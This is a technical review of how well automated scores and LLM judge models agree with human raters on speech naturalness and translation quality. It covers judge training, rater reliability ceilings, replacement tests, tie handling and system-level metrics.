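| Predictor of listeners' ratings | Audiobox "content enjoyment" | 60.8% |
| Deepfake detector | AASIST | 46.7% |
| Deepfake detector | ADV | 38.3% |
| Judge model | GPT-4o mini Audio | 50.5% |
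| Judge model | Kimi-Audio-7B | 67.0% |
| Judge model | GPT-4o Audio | 67.4% |
| Judge model | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 69.1% |

With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the top three judges are too close to rank, but all three lead UTMOS by much more than that. UTMOS was trained on ratings of older speech generators, whereas the judges had, as far as Zhang and colleagues knew, no training on this task. The ADV detector was wrong so often that choosing the clip it scored as more suspicious would have been right 61.7% of the time, more often than UTMOS was.

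These are still modest results on fairly easy cases. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 70.5% on the test when the prompt asked it to analyse the clips before scoring them. With the same prompt, it agreed with the raters on only about 60% of the 42,000 pairs set aside for training. The raters had disagreed with each other on many of those pairs. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer audio models may do better.

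More elaborate prompts didn't reliably help. Asking for an analysis lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model, from 60.6% to 52.9%. When given 2 to 16 example pairs with the raters' answers, it scored between 48% and 53%, close to guessing. Zhang and colleagues think that open models of this size have trouble following instructions and keeping track of several recordings at once.

### Training a judge to reason

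Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in two stages to judge naturalness. They first had Gemini-2.5-Flash write an analysis of each of the 42,000 training pairs, covering intonation, pace and clarity and ending with a score for each clip. In about 25,000 pairs, Gemini gave the higher score to the clip the raters preferred. Training Qwen to imitate the analyses of those pairs raised its accuracy on the test to 75.3%.

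The other 17,000 pairs, where Gemini had disagreed with the raters, were used in a second stage of reinforcement learning. Qwen wrote eight analyses of each pair. An analysis earned a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the raters' and -1 if it didn't. The training method compares each reward with the average for that pair. If two of the eight verdicts are right, the average is -0.5, so the rewards for the right ones are 1.5 above it and those for the wrong ones 0.5 below. Training then makes the text of the right analyses more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight verdicts are the same, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the pair.

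This stage raised accuracy to 77.2%, and taking the majority verdict of ten separate analyses raised it to 79.4%. Zhang and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry reward model from the same Qwen model and the same 42,000 pairs, which reached 72.7%.

The paper credits the difference to reasoning, but the two models differed in other ways too. The reasoning judge heard both clips together, while a Bradley–Terry model scores each clip separately. The judge also learned from 25,000 analyses by a stronger model, so the claim that both models trained on "the same data" is true only of the human choices. A fairer test would be to train a third model to hear both clips and name a winner without any analysis. If it also reached about 77%, the written reasoning would not explain the difference.

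Both trained models beat every untrained judge in the test. This weakens the case for relying on instructions alone, at least for speech and for the audio models of 2025. The best judge of naturalness was a general model trained on tens of thousands of human choices. Its developers have also used it to train speech generators.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues paired recordings of two voice actors with copies of their voices made by SeedTTS, a commercial generator whose speech was not in the training data. They counted the real recording in each pair as the more natural one.

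| Automated score | Picked the real recording |
|---|---|
| ADV deepfake detector | 99.8% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 85.4% |
| Reasoning judge, after both stages | 62.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50.8% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 50.4% |
| Reasoning judge, after the first stage only | 40.8% |

The detector that did worst on naturalness was almost perfect here, while Gemini performed at about chance. Gemini may not have been wrong, though, because no listeners rated these pairs. If the copies were good enough, people might also have found them as natural as the originals. The drop to 40.8% after the first stage is more worrying. Zhang and colleagues suspect that imitating Gemini's analyses made the model memorise their patterns, and that the second stage partly undid this.

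### Whether the reasons explain the verdict

One of the main attractions of a judge model is that it can explain its verdict in writing. If it writes that one voice lost because it pauses in the wrong places, a developer can listen for the pauses and fix them. But the explanation helps only if the pauses affected the verdict. A judge might choose a clip because it has less background hiss, then write a plausible explanation that credits its rhythm.

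The training did little to prevent this. In the first stage, Zhang and colleagues kept an analysis if its verdict matched the raters' choice, and with only two clips to choose from, a bad analysis will often do so. Suppose Gemini could hear the difference in 20% of the pairs and guessed in the rest. It would be right in 60% of the pairs (the 20% it could hear plus half of the other 80%), which is about what happened, and two thirds of the analyses kept would be lucky guesses. The true share is probably lower, because a judge can have some evidence without being sure, and some of the raters' choices were mistaken. Still, the first stage didn't check the reasoning, and neither did the second, where the reward depended only on the final verdict.

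Afterwards, Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, a text model, to check whether each analysis favoured the clip that received the higher score. About 98% did, so the analyses rarely contradicted their own verdicts. But DeepSeek-V3 had no access to the audio, so an invented reason would still pass if it favoured the higher-scoring clip.

Speech researchers also rated a sample of the analyses from 1 (mostly invented) to 3 (correct, with concrete details from the audio). Gemini averaged 2.00 and the fully trained judge 2.17, a difference well within the margin of error. A score of 2 means the analysis was right about the general tendency but vague or partly wrong about the details a developer would need to fix a voice.

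Zhang and colleagues found that the trained judge sometimes chose a clean but robotic clip when people preferred a livelier one with slight background noise. A more direct check of the judge's analysis would be to remove the noise from the livelier clip and ask the judge to compare the clips again. If the verdict changed but the original analysis never mentioned noise, the analysis had left out something that affected the verdict. The consistency check and the experts' ratings could not reveal this omission because neither involved changing a recording.

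Developers who only want to know which voice is better can ignore the judge's reasons and compare its verdicts with those of human raters. Garland and Berger do not use reasons at all. Before using a judge's comments to improve a voice, developers should edit a few clips to check that the faults listed there change the verdict.

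## How much agreement is possible when raters disagree

When an automated score and a rater disagree about which voice sounds more natural, either may be wrong, or the rater may have unusual taste. Agreement of 60% could therefore come from a weak score, or from a good score checked against noisy ratings. Knowing how well the raters agree with one another helps distinguish these two cases.

Automated and human scores can disagree because either is wrong, and translation offers a fairly clear example of each case. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compares four judge models with human annotators. For English to Egyptian Arabic, about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the wrong variety. Both the annotators and the models were instructed to give these a zero. The annotators consistently did, but the models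 wrongly gave high scores because the meaning was accurate. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, two rounds of human scores agreed no better than chance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with one round far more than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that one of the human rounds was faulty.

### Agreement beyond chance

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance, which is why the *SEAHORSE* annotators' 89% agreement on grammar gave an alpha of only 0.35. It compares two kinds of disagreement:

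$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between ratings of the same output, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected after shuffling the ratings among the outputs. The annotators disagreed 11% of the time. An alpha of 0.35 means that shuffled answers would have disagreed about 17% of the time, since 1 - 0.11/0.17 = 0.35. Shuffled answers disagree that often when just over 90% of all answers are "yes".

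For scores, alpha measures disagreement as the average squared difference. Suppose one rater gives three clips 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The correlation between the raters is 1, but their scores for each clip have a squared difference of 4. The average squared difference between any two of the six scores is also 4, so alpha is 0. Alpha can therefore be low because some raters are stricter than others, even if they all rank the clips in the same order.

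A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. In the WMT ratings from 2025, agreement among human annotators was below that threshold for nearly every language pair and type of text. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that the threshold may be unrealistic for detailed translation ratings.

They also replaced each round of human ratings in turn with a model's ratings and recalculated alpha. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, alpha was significantly higher than it was between people in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, and significantly lower in 20. They warn against treating a higher alpha as a reason to replace the annotators, because the human agreement it exceeded was weak.

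### Seven ratings for each conversation

Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026), in *GSRM*, collected ratings of 6,579 synthetic conversations, each about 49 seconds long, from an average of 6.8 listeners per recording. The listeners judged seven qualities:

- how expressive the voice was
- whether the expression suited the context
- intonation
- pacing
- breaths, pauses and fillers such as "uh"
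- mispronunciation
- overall human-likeness, the closest of the seven to naturalness

Shen and colleagues used these ratings to train a judge model that explains its scores. To create the training material, they used a program that located every vowel in a recording, measured its pitch, loudness and length, and turned the measurements into labels such as "low" or "very high". GPT-4o then read the labels with the transcript and wrote notes on each utterance, for example that a long vowel in "bath" might mean uneven pacing. It was then given the listeners' ratings and wrote an assessment explaining how the notes supported them. Finally, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to produce the notes, the assessment and the scores from the sound alone.

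They tested the result, GSRM, on 1,000 held-out recordings and on 490 conversations from a different speech generator, each rated by at least five listeners. The table shows correlations with the listeners' average rating for human-likeness. For NISQA and UTMOSv2, a successor to UTMOS, it gives the better of two versions.

| Automated score | How it works | Same generator | Different generator |
|---|---|---|---|
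| NISQA | Predicts listeners' ratings | -0.104 | 0.229 |
| UTMOSv2 | Predicts listeners' ratings | -0.161 | 0.245 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge model that hears the recording | -0.050 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge model that reads the vowel labels | 0.133 | 0.193 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Trained on the new ratings to give scores only | 0.215 | 0.252 |
| Audio aesthetics model | Trained on the new ratings to give scores only | 0.384 | 0.236 |
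| GSRM | Trained to write notes and reasons, then scores | 0.401 | 0.465 |

GSRM's lead over the aesthetics model is negligible on the familiar generator but large on the unfamiliar one. The written notes seem to help, since GSRM's correlation on the unfamiliar generator fell by about 0.08 without them in the training data. It fell by more than 0.12 without the pitch labels.

Once trained, GSRM generates its remarks about pitch from the audio, without a program that measures the vowels, so its notes are still not measurements. Its assessments also imitate explanations that GPT-4o generated after being given the answer. In one demonstration, GSRM gave a recording an overall score of 2, matching the listeners, although it had scored expressiveness, intonation, pacing and fillers between 3 and 5.

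### A higher ceiling than 0.53

Shen and colleagues measured how well listeners agreed with each other by randomly splitting each recording's listeners into two groups, averaging each group's scores and correlating the two sets of averages. This split-half correlation was 0.533 for the first generator and 0.532 for the second. They call it an upper bound on how well an automated score can agree with people, which would put GSRM's 0.465 close to the maximum.

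The real ceiling is probably much higher. Each half has only about 3.4 listeners, and noise in both halves lowers the correlation between them. Shen and colleagues compared GSRM with the average of all the listeners, which is less noisy, and a perfect automated score would add no noise of its own. They don't apply the Spearman–Brown formula, which corrects for the size of the panel, so the following calculation is not from their paper.

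Let $T$ be the average score that a recording would get from an unlimited number of similar listeners. The average of half a panel is $T$ plus random noise. If $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of $T$ across recordings and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the noise, the correlation between two halves is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

because $T$ is all that the halves have in common. The full panel has twice as many listeners, which halves the variance of the noise. Its reliability, the correlation to expect between it and another panel of the same size, is

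$$R = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2/2} = \frac{2r}{1+r} = \frac{1.066}{1.533} \approx 0.70$$

A perfect score would equal $T$ for every recording. Its correlation with the full panel's average would be

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2/2}} = \sqrt{R} \approx 0.83$$

The same reasoning gives approximate ceilings for other panel sizes.

| Listeners per recording | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation with it |
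|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3.4 (half the panel) | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 6.8 (the full panel) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Dividing GSRM's correlations by 0.83 removes the effect of the listeners' noise and gives about 0.48 for the first generator and 0.56 for the second. A single listener's scores would have a correlation of about 0.50 with $T$, so GSRM is roughly as informative as one extra listener. This makes it useful and far better than UTMOSv2, but a score could still correlate much more strongly with $T$.

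The figure of 0.83 is approximate, because some recordings had more listeners than others. It also assumes that the two halves are comparable and that listeners make independent errors. Shared errors are a bigger problem, because they appear in both halves and count as part of $T$. This would happen if, for example, most listeners mistook an unfamiliar accent for a machine's. The ceiling also depends on how much the recordings differ in quality. If they were all about equally good, $\sigma_T^2$ would be small and even a perfect score would correlate weakly with the panel's ratings.

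### A steady judge and ten annotators

In *Hy-MT3*, the translation judge TransRubric also did about as well as a good single rater. Its pairwise accuracy was 59.9%, compared with an average of 54.7% for the ten annotators. Three annotators scored higher, at 60.1%, 60.4% and 61.3%, but these differences are too small to be meaningful with 651 pairs drawn from only 217 source texts.

The reference scores were averages of the annotators' scores after revisions by experts, which could give the annotators a large advantage. If all ten annotators had scored at random and nobody had revised the scores, each annotator would still have picked the same winner as the average in about 60% of pairs, because their own scores make up a tenth of the average (1/2 + arcsin(1/√10)/π, if the scores are normally distributed).

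The real annotators averaged less than that. This may be because the experts changed many scores, or because the annotators often gave two translations the same score, which would presumably count as a miss. TransRubric averages the scores of two judge models, so it probably produces fewer ties. If ties explain the low human figure, part of TransRubric's lead comes from its finer scale.

TransRubric's scores also varied much less than the annotators' (a standard deviation of 3.3 points against 15.6), but that doesn't make them more accurate. A program that gave every translation 80 points would have a standard deviation of 0 and be useless. A rater's average squared error has two parts:

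$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Running a program repeatedly and averaging its scores reduces only the variance. If it scores fluent mistranslations 10 points too high in every run, the average will also be 10 points too high. Averaging the scores of ten people reduces the effect of their individual biases as well, as long as the biases differ. If the annotators' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 15.6 points, the standard deviation of their average is 15.6/√10, or about 5 points, so a panel can be fairly accurate even if its members seem erratic.

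### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test that needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 outputs:

1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each output, check whether the model or that rater came closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts as a win for both.
3. Test whether the model's share of wins is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$.
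4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for making several comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three listeners score a clip 2, 4 and 4, and the model scores it 4. When the first listener is set aside, the model matches the other two exactly and wins. When the second is set aside, the model and that listener have the same score, so both get a win.

The allowance reflects the money and time that a model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. The allowance means that a model can pass while being slightly worse than the people it would replace. For example, with an allowance of 0.1, a model that wins on 75% of outputs can pass against a rater who wins on 80%, given enough outputs, because it only has to beat 70%.

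Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. On a set of summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and factual consistency. Only Mistral-7B, a small model, passed for consistency. People had given 89% of the summaries a 5 on this measure, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s. A model can thus pass by giving the most common rating, even if it can't tell good outputs from bad ones.

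Calderon and colleagues also prove that a model which always predicts the panel's average score never does worse than the rater set aside, if closeness is measured by squared error. The average of all the raters lies between that rater's score and the average of the others, so it can't be further from the others' average than that rater's score is. "Better than a human rater" therefore means closer to the consensus than one person, whose scores may be quite noisy, and not better than a panel. A model that makes the same mistakes as the panel will also pass the test.

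*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people rate different outputs. The test repeatedly draws three human ratings per output, replaces one with the model's, and compares alpha before and after. By default, alpha may fall by up to a tenth of the human disagreement, $1 - \alpha$. On CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with known correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

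The test is much less informative for the generated speech and video that Omar and colleagues examined, because alpha between people was already close to zero. It was 0.05 for ratings of synthetic speech, 0.01 for choices between speech clips and 0.04 for choices between videos. Replacing one of three raters with random answers removes the agreement in two of the three pairs, so alpha should fall by about two thirds.

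| Alpha between people | Alpha with one random rater | Fall | Fall allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.095 |

If alpha between people were 0.05, a model that answered at random would stay well within the test's allowance. In simulations, random models started to pass once alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2.

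Ratings with a low alpha can still be useful once averaged. If one listener's scores have a reliability of 0.05, the average of 20 listeners' scores has a reliability of about 0.51 by the Spearman–Brown formula. When alpha is low, replacing one listener changes little, whether the replacement is good or bad.

### Error or taste

Having people score the same text twice helps separate carelessness from lasting differences between raters. When Zouhar and colleagues showed translators one translation at a time, a translator's two scores for the same text differed by 9.7 points on average, while scores from two different translators differed by 20.0. Carelessness would affect both figures, so much of the 20-point gap probably comes from lasting differences between people, including differences in taste and strictness. Strictness matters little when people choose between two outputs.

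Some of these differences are between groups of listeners. In the test by Onda and colleagues, for example, Japanese listeners found the learners' English more natural than native English listeners did. The Spearman–Brown calculation treats all these differences as noise, which is reasonable for a developer who wants to predict the average listener's rating. But where tastes differ sharply between groups, a score fitted to each group could predict individual ratings better than any single score.

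A model can also pass a replacement test on all raters together but fail it within a smaller group. Omar and colleagues tested this on ratings of chatbot safety. Four models passed when all the annotators were pooled, but only one passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The same check on speech would need at least three ratings per recording from every group of listeners.

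### Keeping only the unanimous pairs

Researchers often remove disagreement from a test by keeping only pairs on which raters agree. *SpeechJudge* took its test set from the 51.5% of pairs on which raters fully agreed. This removes many mistaken labels, but also many of the hardest comparisons.

Suppose that in half of all pairs, 90% of listeners prefer the same clip, and in the other half only 60% do. A perfect score always picks the clip that most listeners prefer. Checked against one listener per pair, it is right (90 + 60)/2 = 75% of the time. Now keep only the pairs on which two listeners agree. They agree on 82% of the clear pairs (0.9² + 0.1²) and 52% of the close ones (0.6² + 0.4²), so clear pairs become more common in the test. The perfect score's accuracy rises to

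$$\frac{0.9^2 + 0.6^2}{0.82 + 0.52} = \frac{1.17}{1.34} \approx 87\%$$

A weaker score that was no better than chance on close pairs would rise from 70% to 80%, which would hide its failure on those pairs.

Filtering the test set also makes comparisons between automated judges and people misleading. Two *SpeechJudge* raters agreed on 69.0% of pairs when neither called a tie, and the trained judge reached 77.2% on the test set. This doesn't show that the judge is better than a person, because the test set left out pairs on which raters disagreed, while the 69.0% includes them. A fair comparison would have new listeners judge the same 1,000 test pairs.

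## Agreement on single outputs and agreement on system rankings

Noise in human ratings limits how well an automated score can agree with people on one recording, but much of that noise cancels out when evaluators average over hundreds of recordings. The score's own errors also cancel out if they are random. An automated score can therefore be inaccurate on single outputs and still rank generators correctly. It can also be accurate on single outputs but rank generators incorrectly.

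### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

In the invented scores below, raters and two programs judge three speech generators, A, B and C, each reading the same five sentences.

| Scores from | Generator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | A | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7.0 |
| Raters | B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Raters | C | 8 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Program P | A | 4 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7.0 |
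| Program P | B | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Program P | C | 5 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 6.2 |
| Program Q | A | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7.0 |
| Program Q | B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Program Q | C | 9 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 7.2 |

Program P is wrong by 1 to 4 points on every recording. Each sentence gives three pairs of recordings to compare, and P agrees with the raters on only 7 of the 15 pairs. But its errors for each generator add up to zero, so its averages are exactly right and it ranks the generators correctly.

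Program Q copies the raters' scores and adds 1 point to everything from generator C. It agrees with the raters on all 15 pairs, including the tie between A and B on sentence 3, because the extra point never changes which recording in a pair scores higher. But it does change the averages, turning A's 0.8-point lead over C into a 0.2-point lead for C.

Real errors rarely cancel exactly, but averaging reduces random ones. If a program's random errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard deviation of the error in its average is 3/√5, or 1.3 points, over 5 outputs and 0.13 points over 500. A constant bias of 1 point stays at 1 point however many outputs are averaged. Testing on more outputs therefore makes rankings from a program like P more reliable, but it only makes the wrong ranking from a program like Q look more certain.

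Real metrics can have this kind of bias. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to pick one. Gao, Sicilia and Shi found signs of bias in MetricX on Czech-to-Ukrainian translations. For some pairs of systems, MetricX scores on 880 texts were less likely to reveal a real difference than human ratings of 80 texts.

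### Measuring agreement on systems

WMT has changed its measure of system-level agreement several times (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*). Until 2013 it used Spearman's rank correlation, which penalises swapping two nearly equal systems as much as swapping two very different ones. In 2014 it switched to Pearson's correlation, which accounts for the distances between scores.

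One unusually good or bad system can dominate Pearson's correlation. In the table, Q and the raters both score B far below the other two systems, so their averages have a correlation of 0.88 even though Q ranks the wrong system first. Without B, the correlation would be -1.

In 2021 WMT therefore adopted pairwise accuracy. Q orders two of the three pairs correctly, so it scores 67%. This measure limits the influence of an outlying system, but it ignores the size of the gaps between systems. It is also coarse. The 14 English-to-German systems of 2022 form 91 pairs, so only 92 values are possible, and the 21 metrics that Thompson and colleagues compared had just 11 different values, with five metrics tied on one of them.

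Soft pairwise accuracy, which WMT adopted in 2024, scores each pair of systems by how close the human and automated p-values are, rather than as right or wrong, and averages the results over all pairs. Each p-value comes from a permutation test of whether system $i$ is better than system $j$. In each shuffle, the test randomly keeps or swaps the two systems' scores for every sentence, then recalculates $i$'s average minus $j$'s. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which this difference is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means $i$ is clearly better, a value near 1 means $j$ is, and 0.5 means the scores show no difference.

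Five sentences allow only 2⁵ = 32 shuffles, so the p-values for the table are easy to work out. The raters' scores for A minus those for C are -1, -1, -1, 3 and 4, which add up to 4. Each shuffle gives these differences a different combination of plus and minus signs, and 9 of the 32 combinations add up to 4 or more, so the p-value is 9/32 = 0.28.

| Comparison | Raters | Program P | Program Q |
|---|---|---|---|
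| A better than B | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| A better than C | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| B better than C | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

P's soft pairwise accuracy is 0.89 and Q's is 0.86. The difference is small, even though Q ranks C above A, because the raters' scores are only weak evidence that A is better. If the same pattern of scores repeated over 500 sentences, the evidence would be strong, and P would score 1.00 and Q 0.67.

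On the 2022 English-to-German data, soft pairwise accuracy gave all 21 metrics different values. It also raised the number of metric pairs with a statistically significant difference from 108 to 163, out of 210. The average increase over six datasets was 31%. The metrics' scores stayed similar, so the change mainly separated metrics that had looked equal.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi call soft pairwise accuracy a heuristic, because a p-value is neither the size of a difference nor the probability that one system is better. In their tests, Pearson's correlation separated more pairs of metrics than soft pairwise accuracy did on each of six datasets, for example 355 against 306 on English to German. But Pearson's correlation may separate metrics clearly because of one outlying system, so these results don't make it the better measure.

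Every system-level measure also depends on which systems take part. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, split the human error score of each translation system into accuracy errors, $a$, and fluency errors, $f$, and define the balance between them as

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_f^2}$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations across systems. If the systems' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and their fluency scores 1 point, $\beta$ is 0.9. A metric that ignores fluency could then rank the systems almost perfectly, while an excellent measure of naturalness might look poor. The balance varies a great deal between WMT datasets. Shayegh and Kazemi propose giving some systems more weight than others to reach a chosen balance, so a researcher interested in naturalness could choose a lower $\beta$.

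### Ties between single outputs

Single outputs often tie in human ratings, though whole systems almost never do. In the 2022 English-to-German evaluation, raters gave equal scores to 53% of the pairs of translations of the same source text, mostly because neither translation had an error. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows that how ties are handled can decide which metric ranks first. MetricX and COMET-22 output long decimals and each gave equal scores to about 1% of pairs, while GEMBA, running on GPT-4, gave round numbers and tied 70% of pairs.

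WMT had measured agreement on single translations with several versions of Kendall's correlation. One version counted every tie in a metric's scores as a mistake. Another, $\tau_b$, is undefined when all the translations of a text tie, so WMT left those texts out of the average. This left 773 texts for MaTESe, a metric that marks errors, and 1,133 for MetricX. MaTESe had the higher average correlation, but on its 773 texts MetricX did better, 0.296 to 0.281. Developers could have exploited the rule by creating ties. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded MetricX's scores into a few broad bands, many difficult texts dropped out of the average and its correlation rose sharply.

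Their replacement is a pairwise accuracy that gives credit for ties:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs that the raters and the metric put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $T_h$ counts pairs that tie only in the raters' scores, $T_m$ counts pairs that tie only in the metric's, and $T_{hm}$ counts pairs that tie in both. For program P, $C$ is 7, $D$ is 7 and $T_h$ is 1, so its accuracy is 7/15, or 47%. For program Q, $C$ is 14 and $T_{hm}$ is 1, so its accuracy is 100%.

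A metric that scores to many decimal places would still miss nearly every tie, because it rarely gives two outputs exactly the same score. Tie calibration solves this by counting any difference below a threshold as a tie, and choosing the threshold that maximizes the metric's accuracy. For COMET-22 the best threshold was 0.11, so scores of 0.85 and 0.80 counted as a tie. The table shows how the ranks of four of the 18 metrics changed on the English-to-German data.

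| Metric | Kendall's $\tau_b$ | Kendall, ties as mistakes | Accuracy with tie calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| MaTESe | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| GEMBA (GPT-4) | 1 | 15 | 6 |

Tie calibration can add ties but can't break them, so it doesn't help a judge model that gives many outputs the same round number. The resulting accuracies are also hard to interpret, because a program that labelled every pair a tie would have scored 53.4% on this data, not far below MetricX's 60.5%.

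### Correlating the differences

Pairwise accuracy treats a 1-point gap and a 20-point gap alike, so tiny differences in the human scores can affect a metric's result as much as large ones. Pearson's correlation takes the size of gaps into account, but when researchers calculate it on single outputs by pooling all the translations, a metric can do well just by predicting which source texts are hard to translate. In the 2024 English-to-German data, a control metric that used only the source text ranked 13th of 26 on this pooled correlation, although it gave every translation of a text the same score.

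Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, instead correlate differences between translations of the same text. Write $\Delta h$ for the difference in human scores and $\Delta s$ for the difference in automated scores. Each pair counts in both directions, so the differences average zero and Pearson's formula simplifies to

$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum \Delta h \, \Delta s}{\sqrt{\sum (\Delta h)^2 \, \sum (\Delta s)^2}}$$

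The sums include all pairs for all texts, and PDP stands for pairwise difference Pearson. Over the 15 pairs in the invented table, program P gets 22/√(86 × 226) = 0.16 and program Q gets 88/√(86 × 100) = 0.95. A metric that uses only the source gets 0 because its differences are all zero.

On English-to-German data from 2023, Dilanni and Deutsch treated two later rounds of human ratings as if they were metrics. The rounds ranked 5th and 8th of 34 on tie-calibrated accuracy, but 1st and 2nd on the new measure, PDP. On the 2024 data, another control metric, which saw the translation but not the source, ranked 6th of 26 on tie-calibrated accuracy and 16th on PDP. Dilanni and Deutsch count this drop as a success for PDP, since such a metric can judge fluency but can't check the translation's meaning against the source. On English to Spanish, however, the metric rose from 10th to 7th under PDP.

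The assumption behind that argument, that accuracy should matter more than fluency, is reasonable for translation quality but unhelpful for measuring naturalness. Dilanni and Deutsch also tested hypothetical metrics that each found every error of one type and no others. The table shows three of the 23 types.

| Type of error | Errors marked | Average penalty | Rank on accuracy | Rank on PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
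| Mistranslation | 3,805 | 3.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Unnatural or awkward style | 1,996 | 1.8 | 2 | 8 |
| Not a translation at all | 39 | 25.0 | 16 | 2 |

A perfect detector of unnatural phrasing drops from 2nd to 8th when the measure of agreement changes, because raters deduct few points for each awkward phrase. Researchers testing a measure of naturalness should compare it with ratings of naturalness, whichever statistic they use.

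PDP is also sensitive to a single extreme score, and a bias towards one system barely affects it, as Q's 0.95 shows. Evaluators therefore need a system-level measure as well. WMT paired PDP with soft pairwise accuracy in 2026, and the two measures ranked some metrics differently. According to *Hy-MT3*, spBLEU, a version of BLEU, did worse than COMET-22 on single translations (0.566 against 0.610) but better on whole systems (0.885 against 0.862). *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) uses soft pairwise accuracy for systems but Kendall's $\tau_b$ for single outputs, following a speech-translation competition.

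### The size of the gaps

A score is calibrated if its numbers mean the same as the raters' numbers, so that a 5-point lead in the score corresponds to a 5-point lead in human ratings. Suppose raters give three generators 50, 60 and 90, and a program gives them 70, 80 and 82. The program ranks them correctly but puts the best only 2 points ahead of the second, instead of 30, which would mislead a developer deciding whether the best one is worth twice the price.

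If a program shrinks every gap between systems' scores by the same factor, a few human ratings are enough to correct it. Shrinking some gaps more than others is harder to correct. Rank correlations and pairwise accuracy can't reveal either fault. Pearson's correlation can detect the uneven distortion but not the constant factor, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged.

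In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024), three people and GPT-4 rated answers from 12 combinations of model, training data and test language. On a scale from 0 to 100, the people's average for naturalness was 98 or 99 for every combination, while GPT-4's averages ranged from 85 to 95, so GPT-4 put up to 10 points between combinations that people rated almost equally. Its naturalness scores were too low by 7.8 points on average, while its correctness scores were off by only 1.3. GPT-4 had the same instructions and the same three possible ratings as the people, so a difference in scales doesn't explain the gap.

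Calibration can also differ between languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine translation metrics on artificial translations of controlled quality and found that equally good translations score differently depending on the language. If a metric always scored Thai translations 10 points below equally good German ones, every system tested on both languages would lose the same amount and the ranking would not change. But if its scores for Thai were also more spread out, Thai would have more influence on the average and could change which system ranks first. *XQ-MEval* proposes rescaling the scores so that their distributions match across languages.

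The thresholds from tie calibration don't solve this problem, because they may not carry over to new data. For Chinese-to-English translation, raters' scores tied on 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022. The threshold that worked best for BLEURT, another learned metric, on one year's data worked poorly on the other year's.

### Agreement for the task at hand

Developers comparing generators need a score that agrees with human judgement at the system level and, above all, isn't biased towards any of those generators. Random errors on single outputs matter less if there are enough outputs. If developers also need to know how much better one generator is than another, the score must be calibrated, or they can correct it with human ratings. The better the score agrees with human judgement on differences between single outputs, the fewer ratings this correction needs.

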